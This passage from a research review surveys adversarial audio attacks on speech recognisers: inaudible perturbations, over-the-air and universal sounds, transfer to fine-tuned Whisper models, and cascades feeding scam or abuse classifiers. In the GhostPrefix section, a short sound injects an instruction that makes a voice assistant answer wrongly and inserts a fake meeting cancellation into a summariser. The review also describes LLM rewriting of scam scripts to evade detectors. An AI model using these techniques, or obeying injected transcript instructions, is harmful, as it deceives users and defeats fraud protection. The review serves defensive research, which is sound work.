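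Whisper seemed likely to do better because OpenAI trained it on a huge and varied collection of recordings, and it copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested it in two ways. One attack tried only to cause mistakes in 75 recordings. The other tried to make Whisper write a fixed command to open a website. The first token of that command was especially hard to force, so they doubled its weight in the loss. These are the results for the multilingual models:

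| Whisper model | Word errors, clean speech | Word errors, random noise as loud as the speech | Word errors, adversarial noise 40 dB quieter than the speech | Exact command written | Signal-to-noise ratio of those successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
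| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

The third and fourth columns are close. Adversarial noise with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude did at least as much damage as random noise at full strength. Training on varied recordings made Whisper tolerant of noise in general but did not protect it against noise designed to fool it.

The success rates for the chosen command are much less certain because they come from only 17 recordings. The small model's 52.9% is 9 out of 17, which is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 77%. For the large model's 14 out of 17, the range is about 57% to 96%. The two ranges overlap, so the table can't show that one model is safer than the other. The paper also says it counts only attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but its averages for the medium and large models don't fit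 that cutoff.

Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection, which runs before transcription. Olivier and Raj made the medium model detect the wrong language using only 30 steps of gradient descent and noise 45 dB below the speech. Word error rates rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data.

Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested one against both Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked version, on recognisers that included Whisper. Other recent work aims to garble or suppress transcripts. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 2% to 35.6% with an attack designed for live speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) took a sound snippet that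 cuts Whisper's transcripts short and made it less audible, while keeping most of its effect on the smaller models.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) prints transcripts from current recognisers, including Whisper Large. In one example, an altered recording of a ten-word sentence about someone roaming around a park was transcribed as a passage about the Olympics that ended with the same question three times, a word error rate of 250%. Random noise changed one word of the same sentence. This single example shows that a recent Whisper model can fail badly, but not how often it does.

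### Same words, no noise or no suspicion

As with text, what an attacker must hide depends on their purpose. Olivier and Raj mention people who want to get hateful speech past an automatic filter. Their audience only needs to hear the same words, so a hiss does no harm. Someone who tampers with a recording that others can check against the original needs the noise to be inaudible. Someone who hides a command in an online video can leave some audible noise, as long as viewers blame it on a cheap microphone.

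There is good evidence that people hear the same words in original and altered recordings. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to type what they heard through headphones in a soundproof room. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original recordings and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. Both rates are high because the texts came from the *Wall Street Journal* and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. In *SirenAttack* (2019), 200 native speakers recognised 93.5% of unaltered clips and 92% of altered ones. However, 38.5% of them found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy, so testing only whether people recognise the words can miss a change that many of them hear.

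Studies disagree on whether people notice the noise. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners described 82% of original recordings as clean, compared with 36% of those altered with masking and 14% of those altered without it. Masking helped, as it had for Qin and colleagues, but listeners still noticed noise in most of the masked recordings. Both studies were small and made their own adversarial examples, so neither shows how audible masked attacks usually are. Qin and colleagues also split their 80 listeners between three tests, leaving too few in each to rule out a modest difference between the 19% and 23% results.

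Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked software that removes background noise from speech, which is a different task from transcription. They lowered all the masking thresholds by 12 dB because listeners in earlier studies had still detected masked noise. Fifteen audio professionals took an ABX test, in which the listener hears two versions of a clip and then says which of them a third clip matches. They were right 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. The difference wasn't significant, but scores varied a lot between people and between clips, so a few listeners may be able to hear the noise reliably even though the average is near chance.

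The results of a listening test also depend on the wording of the question and the choice of controls. Listeners who expect a difference sometimes imagine one, so researchers need to include identical pairs to tell real detection from guessing. In Qin and colleagues' test, 15% of the answers reported a difference between two copies of the same file. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) also used identical pairs, which made up 9 of the 30 pairs its 35 listeners compared.

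Suspicion is the hardest thing to test, because asking listeners about it can make them suspicious. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) came closest, with 25 listeners for each of six recordings made to work through loudspeakers. It first asked whether they had heard anything abnormal, then told them that the recording contained a voice and asked for the words, and finally had them choose from eight phrases. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, when guessing would give about three. So listeners couldn't make out the command in these recordings even when they knew there was a voice. But a person who hears only noise may still wonder why it's there, and a better test would play the recording during an unrelated task and ask about it afterwards.

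### Why signal-to-noise ratio can't replace listeners

Listening tests are slow, so many papers report only a signal-to-noise ratio. Olivier and Raj's comparison of recognisers suggests, as a rough guide, that noise doesn't disturb comprehension at a ratio of 20 dB and is roughly imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which tests attacks at 17 to 37 dB, goes further and says the ratio directly controls how perceptible the noise is.

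Signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to whether people can hear the noise, because masking moves noise to places where they can't hear it, and the ratio compares only total energies. By this ratio, Schönherr and colleagues' attack was quieter with λ at 20 dB (21.76 dB) than with λ at zero (19.38 dB). Yet the noise exceeded the hearing thresholds by less at zero, and 27 listeners rated the sound quality of those clips slightly higher, though the difference wasn't significant. Olivier and Raj found that masking changed the ratio by no more than 3 dB, but among Qin and colleagues' listeners it cut the share of clips in which people heard noise from 66% to 23%.

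A larger study also found that signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to what listeners hear. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers judge how similar altered music clips sounded to the originals. The ratio's correlation with their judgements was 0.18 for ratings and 0.26 for choices between two clips, where 1 would mean the same ranking. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for speech attacks, because some clips had a different pitch or speed. Changing the speed slightly puts the two waveforms out of step, which sharply lowers the ratio even if the music sounds much the same. But an established model of human hearing reached only 0.31 on the choices, so better formulas can't yet replace listeners.

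Calculating the signal-to-noise ratio for each short frame and averaging the results improves the measure by giving quiet passages more influence. Pizarro and colleagues use this average because it follows hearing more closely. *Dompteur* (2021) also used it, but called it only a rough approximation and had people rate the recordings as well. Xie and colleagues reject limits on individual readings because they match hearing poorly, and instead use a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. At that level, the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, and whether anyone would notice it depends on its frequencies and whether the speaker is talking at the time.

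## Do attacks on speech recognition work on live speech, through the air and on unseen models?

In most of the attacks in the previous section, the attacker had the complete recording, knew the recogniser's weights, and fed the altered sound in as a file. Someone attacking live speech may have none of these advantages. The attacker can't know exactly what the speaker will say next, the recogniser may be a private model, and loudspeakers and echoes distort the sound. Researchers have made progress on each of these problems, but have mostly studied them separately.

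### Getting through the room

A microphone picks up a loudspeaker's sound directly and then again as echoes from walls and furniture. A room's *impulse response*, *h*, describes those echoes. It is what the microphone would pick up after a single sharp click. If *x* is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, the microphone's reading at time *n* is

*x*ₕ(*n*) = Σₖ *h*(*k*) · *x*(*n* − *k*)

If a wall returns an echo at 30% strength after a hundredth of a second (160 readings), every reading also contains 30% of the reading from 160 steps earlier. That is enough to ruin a perturbation that depends on exact values.

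The usual remedy is *expectation over transformation*. The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on average over many possible rooms:

minimise over *δ*: average over *h* of loss(echo of (*x* + *δ*) in room *h*, plus noise; *t*)

The echo formula is easy to differentiate, so an attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to each pressure reading. The technique came from work on images, where researchers used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle.

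*CommanderSong* (2018), an early attack through the air, hid 12 spoken commands in songs. It added random noise while searching for the perturbation, instead of simulating echoes. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports that it worked at signal-to-noise ratios of only 1.3 to 1.7 dB, where the perturbation has nearly as much energy as the song.

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* built its perturbations by averaging over 615 recorded impulse responses, and kept them between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz so that loudspeakers and microphones wouldn't cut them off. The researchers hid three short phrases in two four-second music clips. DeepSpeech transcribed the hidden phrase every time, from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. But the signal-to-noise ratios were 0.2 to 13.4 dB, and testing each combination of clip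 and phrase took over 18 hours in a quiet room, because the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each.

An attacker rarely has that kind of access. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) therefore used only simulated rooms in *IMPERIO*. Their program picked a random room size, echo length, and positions for the loudspeaker and microphone, took ten gradient steps, and then picked another room. The target was Kaldi, and the attacker knew its weights.

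In the best set-up, 5 of 20 altered recordings produced the exact target sentence in a real room. Only one or two did when the room had more echo, and none did at the highest echo level. When the search simulated a longer stretch of echo, 2 of 20 worked at every level tested, but the recordings needed louder noise. With the loudspeaker outside an office and the door open, 1 of 20 worked.

Schönherr and colleagues also report that the general attack beat one tailored to the room. On speech, the general attack had a lower word error rate relative to the attacker's sentence (42.2% versus 65.0%), but across speech, music and birdsong, each attack produced the exact sentence from 6 of 60 recordings. They argue that an attacker needs only one success and can prepare many recordings in advance. This argument makes sense for a hidden command, but not for someone trying to disrupt a whole conversation.

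### One sound for any sentence

A perturbation made for one recording rarely works on others. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) made five perturbations, each designed to produce an empty transcript from a single recording. They worked on other recordings 0.7% of the time in one test set and 2.7% in another.

A *universal perturbation* is a fixed sound that works on most recordings, so the attacker can prepare it before anyone speaks. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, built one against DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings:

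1. Add the current perturbation to a recording and check the transcript.
2. If fewer than half of its characters have changed, find the smallest extra sound that changes enough of them.
3. Add that sound to the perturbation, cut off anything above the loudness limit, and go to the next recording.

The process repeats until the perturbation works often enough on recordings that the program hasn't used. The final perturbation, about nine seconds long and 32 dB quieter than the speech, changed at least half of the transcript for 89.06% of unseen recordings. At 42 dB below the speech, it did so for 56.13%.

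This attack only garbles the transcript. Lu and colleagues tried to make three recogniser designs write the same chosen text whatever the speaker said. One was an encoder-decoder called LAS, and another used CTC. The third was RNN-T, which moves through the sound in order, as CTC does, but also takes account of the text it has already written. The attack used a four-second sound, either added to the start of the speech or played before it. These are the success rates on the cleaner of two test sets:

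| Recogniser | Added to speech, empty transcript | Added to speech, "thank you" | Played before speech, empty transcript | Played before speech, "thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 99.35% | 98.74% | 99.54% | 99.92% |
| RNN-T | 14.66% | 1.85% | 41.18% | 35.65% |
| CTC | 3.28% | 0% | 1.26% | 0% |

LAS selects which part of the recording to use for each word. The attack made it concentrate on the first few seconds, output the attacker's text and stop. A CTC recogniser has to output something for every frame, so four seconds of noise can't easily stop it from transcribing the clean speech that follows.

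CTC resists only attacks that try to make it output chosen text. When Lu and colleagues used a universal perturbation just to cause mistakes, the CTC model had the highest word error rate of the three models, at 106.1% compared with 76.0% for LAS.

Longer target phrases were also much harder to produce. Playing a sound before the speech made LAS output "to be or not to be" 66.87% of the time, but adding "that is the question" to the target reduced success to 1.57%. The researchers didn't try to make the sounds inaudible. The one that emptied LAS's transcripts happened to be 31 dB below the speech, but the one for RNN-T was almost as loud as the speech. Limiting the RNN-T sound to 18 dB below the speech cut its success from 41.18% to 3.32%.

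Whisper is also an encoder-decoder, and a much shorter sound can stop it from transcribing speech. *Muting Whisper* (2024) found a 0.64-second segment for each Whisper model that makes the model write nothing when added to the start of almost any recording. A random segment of the same length had no effect. The attacker needs the model's weights to create the segment, but can then reuse it on speech they haven't heard. The segment has to come before the speech, so an attacker can't use it this way once someone has started talking.

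### Predicting what someone will say

A universal perturbation can't adapt to the speaker. Semantic Gambit, the live attack by Xie and colleagues, tries to do so without hearing the future:

1. It listens to the first one to four seconds of speech without making any noise.
2. The target recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, transcribes those seconds.
3. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, predicts up to 15 more tokens.
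4. A small network, the generator, uses the sound heard so far, its transcript and the prediction to create three seconds of noise.
5. The attack adds this noise to the upcoming speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

The researchers trained the generator on about 28,500 audiobook recordings to raise the recogniser's CTC loss. Once trained, it needs one forward pass for each new speaker instead of a search.

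In the strongest test, which let the attacker listen for one second, the word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. This rate understates the damage during the noise, because it covers the whole recording and the noise lasted only three seconds. The median error rate was 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones.

However, the 35.63% result assumes that the noise is ready the instant the attacker stops listening. In fact, the process took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds on a high-end graphics card. The paper also tested delays of half a second and one second. The table gives word error rates, with all but the first column of results averaged over the four listening times:

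| Delay before noise | Semantic Gambit after one second of listening | Semantic Gambit, average | Same generator without text | Universal perturbation | Earlier live attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16.3% | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 second | 18.9% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 6.4% |

The last column is a rebuilt version of Neural Voice Camouflage, a 2022 attack that uses only sound. With a realistic delay, Semantic Gambit still does about three times as much damage as this rebuilt version. But it is only two to three percentage points better than its own generator without text, and about five points better than playing a fixed sound, which doesn't require listening to the speaker.

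It is also unclear how much the prediction helps. When the researchers replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming speech, the strongest result fell from 35.63% to 23.53%, so correct words were less useful than guesses. The version without text omits both the prediction and the transcript of earlier speech, so comparing it with the full attack can't separate their effects. Testing a version that used only the words already spoken would settle the question. If it worked as well, the attacker could drop the language model, which causes about 99% of the delay.

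Xie and colleagues added the noise digitally and left tests through the air to future work. They also set the noise level from the actual loudness of the upcoming speech, which a live attacker would have to estimate. Estimating it from the speech already heard typically shifted the signal-to-noise ratio by only 1.3 dB, so estimating loudness is a much smaller problem than the delay.

### When the attacker doesn't have the model

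Attacks on a private recogniser usually rely on transfer from another model. Neekhara and colleagues made a perturbation for DeepSpeech and also tested it on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different network design. It worked on 63.28% of recordings when it was 30 dB quieter than the speech. At 32 dB quieter, the rate was 42.05%, less than half the rate for DeepSpeech.

Semantic Gambit transferred partly to HuBERT, which resembles wav2vec 2.0 in that both take the raw waveform as input, learn from unlabelled speech, and use CTC. Noise made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to 11.3% on average, and to 19.05% at most.

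The attack failed on Whisper-small. Xie and colleagues tried four versions: the original, one trained against HuBERT, one given the upcoming words, and a universal perturbation. Across twelve combinations of listening time and delay, none raised Whisper's error rate more than about 1.5 percentage points above its usual 4%. The median error rate within the three noisy seconds was zero in every case, so the low overall rates weren't due to averaging over the rest of the recording.

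The results from the four versions make it unlikely that the failure came from a bad prediction or the choice of HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's design explains it. Whisper takes the energy in different frequency bands as input, while the other two models take the raw waveform. Its decoder can also use the surrounding words to guess a damaged one. And because it processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, it has clean speech on both sides of the noise. The experiments didn't test these explanations separately.

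### Private models built on public ones

Many organisations *fine-tune* a public recogniser, meaning they train it further on their own recordings. They may assume that keeping the new weights secret protects them. *TransferBreaker* tested this assumption with four public models, including two versions of Whisper, each fine-tuned on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic.

The attacker had the public model but never queried the fine-tuned one. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, perturbations made on the public models raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Training on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

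The proposed remedy, TransferBreaker, changes adversarial fine-tuning. The standard method makes attacked recordings against the private model as it learns, then trains the model to transcribe them correctly. TransferBreaker instead makes about half of these recordings against the public model, because that is the model an attacker has. It makes the rest using a mixture of both models' gradients, starting with the public model's and giving the private model's more weight over time.

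The training also penalises changes in the model's internal representation. If *h*ₚ is the private model's representation and *h*₀ the public model's, the method minimises

loss(*x*) + 4 · loss(*x* + *δ*) + 2.5 · average of (*h*ₚ(*x* + *δ*) − *h*₀(*x*))²

The last term keeps the private model's representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. These are the average word error rates over all four models and three languages:

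| How the private model was trained | Clean speech | Attack made on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The remedy worsens results on clean speech by 2.5 percentage points, and the model still performs considerably worse under attack than without one. It is also weaker against an attacker who knows about it, who can apply the same training to their own recordings, build a substitute for the private model, and attack that. In tests on Polish and Portuguese with three of the models, this raised word error rates to between 37.2% and 48.9%. Combining six stages of the substitute's training added another two or three points on Polish.

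### Why one attack transfers and another doesn't

An approximation from TransferBreaker's analysis helps to explain how these attacks can transfer so well when Semantic Gambit failed on Whisper. Let *u* be the direction in which a small change does most damage to the attacker's model, and ε the size of the change. The loss of the target model then rises by roughly

ε · (∂ℓ_target/∂*x* · *u*)

The attack transfers if the target's gradient points in a similar direction to *u*, and does almost nothing if it is at right angles to *u*. A fine-tuned model starts with the public model's weights and keeps its design, so it tends to keep the same weaknesses. Wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper have different weights, inputs, training and methods of producing text, so there is much less reason to expect their gradients to point in similar directions.

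The attacks also differed in strength. TransferBreaker's attacker had the whole recording and improved each perturbation over 50 steps, while Semantic Gambit created three seconds of noise in one pass. The failure on Whisper therefore doesn't prove that attacks can't transfer between model designs. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) transferred an attack in the other direction, from Whisper-small to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They converted speech into a neural network's internal features, shifted those features slightly to raise Whisper-small's loss, and rebuilt the sound with a vocoder, a network that turns features into a waveform. The rebuilt speech had word error rates of 39.80% on HuBERT and 42.12% on wav2vec 2.0. Their method limits how far the features move rather than how loud the noise is, so these rates aren't directly comparable with results at 20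 or 27 dB.

The origin of a company's model therefore matters more than whether its weights are secret. An attacker who correctly guesses that a service uses a fine-tuned Whisper can prepare an attack using the public version.

### Commercial services

Zhan and colleagues distinguish between sending a file to a service's programming interface and playing sound to a device. Uploaded audio doesn't travel through a room, so an attack that works on an uploaded file doesn't show that the same recording would work on a smart speaker.

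In 2017, Cissé and colleagues changed the transcripts of the Google Voice app using recordings prepared against another recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, but according to *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, they couldn't make it write words of their choice. Xie and colleagues cite ALIF, a 2024 attack on black-box speech platforms, and a 2022 study which found that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. Some older black-box attacks worked through the air, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that listeners can easily make out the hidden command once they know to expect one.

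The 2026 results all come from public models, or from versions that the researchers fine-tuned themselves to stand in for private ones. Xie and colleagues state that they attacked no deployed system. Their attack works when the attacker doesn't know the words in advance, but it doesn't account for room acoustics. The attacks in TransferBreaker and in Liao and colleagues' paper work on unseen models but need the complete recording.

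## What happens to a classifier that reads only the transcript?

Most of the speech attacks in the last two sections count as successful once the transcript is wrong. In a cascade, however, people may never read the transcript. A second model uses it to decide whether a call is a scam, whether a voice message is abusive or what a customer wants, and the attacker's aim is to change that decision.

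Write *f* for the recogniser, *c* for the classifier and *x* for the recording. The cascade's output is

*c*(*f*(*x*))

An attacker who can't interfere with training has two ways to change this output:

- Alter the sound, so that *f* writes words that nobody said.
- Alter the wording, so that *f* writes a correct transcript and *c* misjudges it.

A classifier that reads only the transcript can't detect altered audio by comparing the speech with the transcript. Suppose one caller reads out a shopping list (*x*₁), and another asks for a bank transfer over noise that makes the recogniser *f* write the same shopping list (*x*₂). Then *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), so *c*(*f*(*x*₁)) = *c*(*f*(*x*₂)) however the classifier *c* is trained. Retraining might help it detect gibberish transcripts, but a fluent false transcript looks like any other transcript.

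The cascade hinders the attacker in one way: the transcript is text, so no gradient runs from the classifier's score back to the sound. The attacker can get round this by first choosing a sentence that *c* accepts, then searching for a perturbation that makes *f* write it, as Carlini and Wagner did. Choosing the sentence is easy, because the victim hears the recording, so the transcript doesn't have to match its meaning, and almost any bland sentence will pass a scam detector. The attacker can instead change the spoken words, which takes no signal processing or knowledge of the recogniser, but the new words must still deceive the victim.

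Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, mention that an attacker could also make a harmless recording appear to contain hate speech, so that a platform rejects it or bans its author.

### One wrong word or four

A scam detector could add up word weights, as the early spam filters did. In this example, "transfer" has a weight of +1.4, "urgent" +1.1, "account" +0.9 and every other word 0. The detector adds a bias of −2.2 and flags the call if the total is above zero. A caller says the ten words "this is urgent please transfer the money to your account".

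| What the recogniser writes | Word error rate | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct words | 0% | 1.4 + 1.1 + 0.9 − 2.2 = 1.2 | Scam |
| "answer" instead of "transfer" | 10% | −0.2 | Not a scam |
| "that", "was", "a" and "in" instead of "this", "is", "the" and "to" | 40% | 1.2 | Scam |
| Nothing | 100% | −2.2 | Not a scam |

One wrong word can change the verdict, while four wrong words can leave it unchanged. The last row shows that a detector that looks only for signs of guilt will pass an empty transcript. An attacker could produce one with the short sound from *Muting Whisper*. A developer can at least treat a blank transcript of an audible call as suspicious.

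Modern classifiers use context, so one word rarely decides everything. Still, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, found a similar pattern in language models that turn spoken requests into software commands. In "set the temperature to 22", writing "a" for "the" is harmless, but writing "32" for "22" sets the wrong temperature. They took 210 requests and made one small error of each kind in every request, keeping the number and type of edits the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of error cost:

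| Word affected | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant content word | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Function word | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other detail of the request | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Word showing what the user wants done | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Name | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Number | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Negation | 25.7 | 23.3 |

About 30% of the failures caused by these edits involved the wrong command, a wrong decision about whether to issue one, or unusable output. The rest had the right command with wrong details, so a classifier that only sorts calls by intent might still label them correctly.

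Ordinary recognition errors also reduced accuracy. On 594 requests, Qwen got 82.3% right from correct transcripts and 71.9% to 74.9% from the output of three recognisers, whose word error rates were only 6.3% to 8.1%. The command was wrong for 20 of the 42 transcripts with an error in a negation, compared with 19 of the 201 with an error in a function word. Some transcripts had several errors, so these counts don't isolate the effect of each type. Both language models are small, and the speech was synthetic.

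Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, added echo and office noise to long conversations, transcribed them with Whisper, and then corrected one type of word at a time. They tested summarising, answering questions and labelling what each speaker was doing, such as asking or stating. Correcting names usually helped most, while correcting verbs helped surprisingly little. The four language models tolerated some errors before their results fell measurably, and GPT-4o-mini, which summarised clean transcripts best, fell behind the others on bad ones.

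Word error rate is still useful as a rough guide, because ordinary errors fall on important and unimportant words alike. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a Persian benchmark, models with lower word error rates consistently did better at detecting intent, translating and answering questions about what someone said. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) estimates that 53% to 68% of the errors left by its recognisers keep the meaning. That estimate may be too high, because the paper measures meaning by the distance between sentence embeddings, and Chiang and Lee found that such embeddings barely change when a word is replaced by its antonym.

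Word error rate doesn't reliably track harm when an attacker chooses which words to change. A targeted attack could do serious damage with a low word error rate, while an untargeted one with a high rate might not change the classifier's verdict. Qin and colleagues noted in 2019 that untargeted attacks on speech recognisers often only introduce spelling errors. So we can't infer from the garbled transcripts in the last two sections how often a scam detector or an abuse filter would have failed.

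### A short sound before the speech

An attacker who can put whole sentences into a transcript doesn't need to find the one word that matters to the classifier. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) made short sounds that change the transcript when played before the victim speaks. Each sound works on speech the attacker hasn't heard. It can add a phrase to the start of the transcript and leave the rest unchanged, or replace the whole transcript with a sentence the attacker chose.

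To add a phrase *a*, the attacker looks for a sound *p* that works on average over many recordings *x*:

minimise over *p*: average of loss(*f*(*p* followed by *x*); *a* followed by *f*(*x*))

The second half of the target, *f*(*x*), is the recogniser's ordinary transcript of the speech. Including it penalises sounds that garble the later words, because garbled words might reveal the attack. To replace the whole transcript, the attacker uses only the chosen sentence as the target. The decoder then writes that sentence and the end-of-transcript marker, and stops before transcribing the victim's words.

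For attacks played through the air, Liu and colleagues also simulated echoes, background noise, loudspeaker limits and a random pause of up to two seconds on either side of the sound. They started with a phone notification or a car horn and kept the altered sound close to the original.

| | Phrase added | Transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisers tested with files | 13 | 8 |
| Length of the sound in those tests | 1 to 1.5 seconds | 1.75 to 3 seconds |
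| Average success with files | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| Recognisers tested through the air | 3 | 2 |
| Average success through the air | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Distance from loudspeaker to laptop indoors | 20 cm | 10 cm |

The thirteen recognisers include six versions of Whisper and five CTC models. Adding a phrase worked on the CTC models too, but Liu and colleagues didn't report replacing the CTC models' transcripts. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a sound at the start rarely stops a CTC recogniser from transcribing the speech that follows.

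An added phrase counts as a success if the transcript begins with it, even if the rest changes. In the tests with files, the rest of the transcript differed from the ordinary one by 10% to 21% for the Whisper models and by 1% to 4% for the others. The effect of those extra errors depends on where they fall, as the scam example shows.

The physical tests took place in an office, a noisy flat and a car. With the car moving at 40 to 50 miles per hour, adding a phrase worked in 77% to 83% of trials, depending on the recogniser, and replacing the transcript worked in 73%. Liu and colleagues also tested live conversation with five speakers, playing the sound as someone began to talk or during a pause.

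Two demonstrations showed how the sound could affect programs that use the transcript. In one, a user asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The sound added an instruction to answer wrongly, and the assistant answered Albuquerque. In the other, the sound added a sentence to a meeting transcript saying that next week's meeting was cancelled, and the note-taking program included the cancellation in its summary.

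These are two selected examples, with no count of how often the trick fails. Both programs also pass the transcript to a language model that writes an answer or summary, so neither example tests a classifier. In a classifier, an added phrase would work much like the good words that spammers added to their emails. But no word in the scam example has a negative weight, so an added phrase would not lower the score, while a replaced transcript would score −2.2.

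Zoom's transcription ran alongside the voice assistant and recorded only the user's question. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people wouldn't notice the sound, but Zoom's software isn't a human listener. A simpler explanation is that a sound made for Whisper didn't transfer to a different recogniser. All the attacks needed access to the target model's weights, and the paper leaves attacks on private services to future work.

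The listening test is better evidence of how people hear the attack. Twenty listeners who had not been warned about an attack rated real environmental sounds 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness and the attack sounds only 2.4 to 2.9. The attack sounds might still go unnoticed in a busy room, but listeners clearly found them less natural than a real notification or horn.

The short distances matter less for a scammer, who controls one end of the call and could feed the sound straight into it. But phone lines compress speech, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the effect of compression. A scammer might also have to repeat the sound, because many systems transcribe long calls in separate segments.

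### Rewording a scam call

A scammer could instead change the script. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) used four language models to rewrite transcripts of real Korean scam calls. The models rephrased suspicious expressions and added friendly small talk. Li and colleagues then tested the rewritten transcripts on ten word-frequency classifiers they had trained on 609 scam calls and 609 everyday conversations.

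GPT-4o's rewrites of all 609 scam calls reduced average accuracy from 97.66% to 81.35%. Accuracy fell most for a gradient-boosting model, from 95.5% to 64.5%, but by only 2.9 percentage points for random forest, which combines many decision trees. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5's rewrites reduced accuracy by an average of 33.83 points, compared with 16.16 for GPT-4o's, but Qwen2.5's often drifted off topic. A GPT-4o rewrite cost less than one US cent and took about nine seconds.

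The before and after figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is accuracy on a test set of 244 scam calls and ordinary conversations, and the second is accuracy on scam calls alone. The gradient-boosting model made 11 mistakes on the test set. If half of that set were scams, it originally caught between 91% and 100% of them, so detection fell by roughly 26 to 36 points. The attack also looks less impressive against the better classifiers, and a company could choose the random forest. But a scammer who could query that classifier might find rewrites that evade it.

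Li and colleagues fed the rewritten calls to the classifiers as text, without having them spoken and transcribed again, so the study tests *c* without *f*. Recognition errors could help the scammer by removing further suspicious words, or hurt the scammer by turning innocent words into suspicious ones. The printed Korean examples are strings of word fragments with much of the grammar missing, so it is hard to tell whether a caller could use them as a script.

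Small talk needn't change the meaning of a scam call, since "How has your week been?" doesn't weaken a demand for money in the next sentence. The rewrite in the paper's main example changes much more. In the English translation, the original says that a fraud involved the victim's bank accounts, and mentions an investigation of sorts, with verified account details and a business licence. In the rewrite, the speaker is curious about how people use an account, says that a friend had a problem, and hopes to exchange ideas. The rewrite still mentions the banks and the licence, but it drops the claim that the victim is involved in a fraud, which was the reason to obey the caller, so a classifier that labels this conversation harmless may be right.

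Li and colleagues argue that the rewrites keep the original intent because such terms survive and GPT-4o's rewrites have BERTScores between 0.72 and 0.75. But a rewrite can lose a threat and still get a similar score, and no human raters checked whether the calls would still deceive anyone. Sim and Kim (2025), in *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, also used transcripts to build an adversarial test set for phone-scam detectors.

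### From the sound to the verdict

A full test of a cascade would alter real speech, record what the recogniser wrote and count the classifier's mistakes. Published studies tend to cover only part of this. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose call for help becomes a message that all is well, but the survey treats word error rate as the main measure. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) attacks a model that outputs the user's intent from speech, but does so by poisoning its training data.

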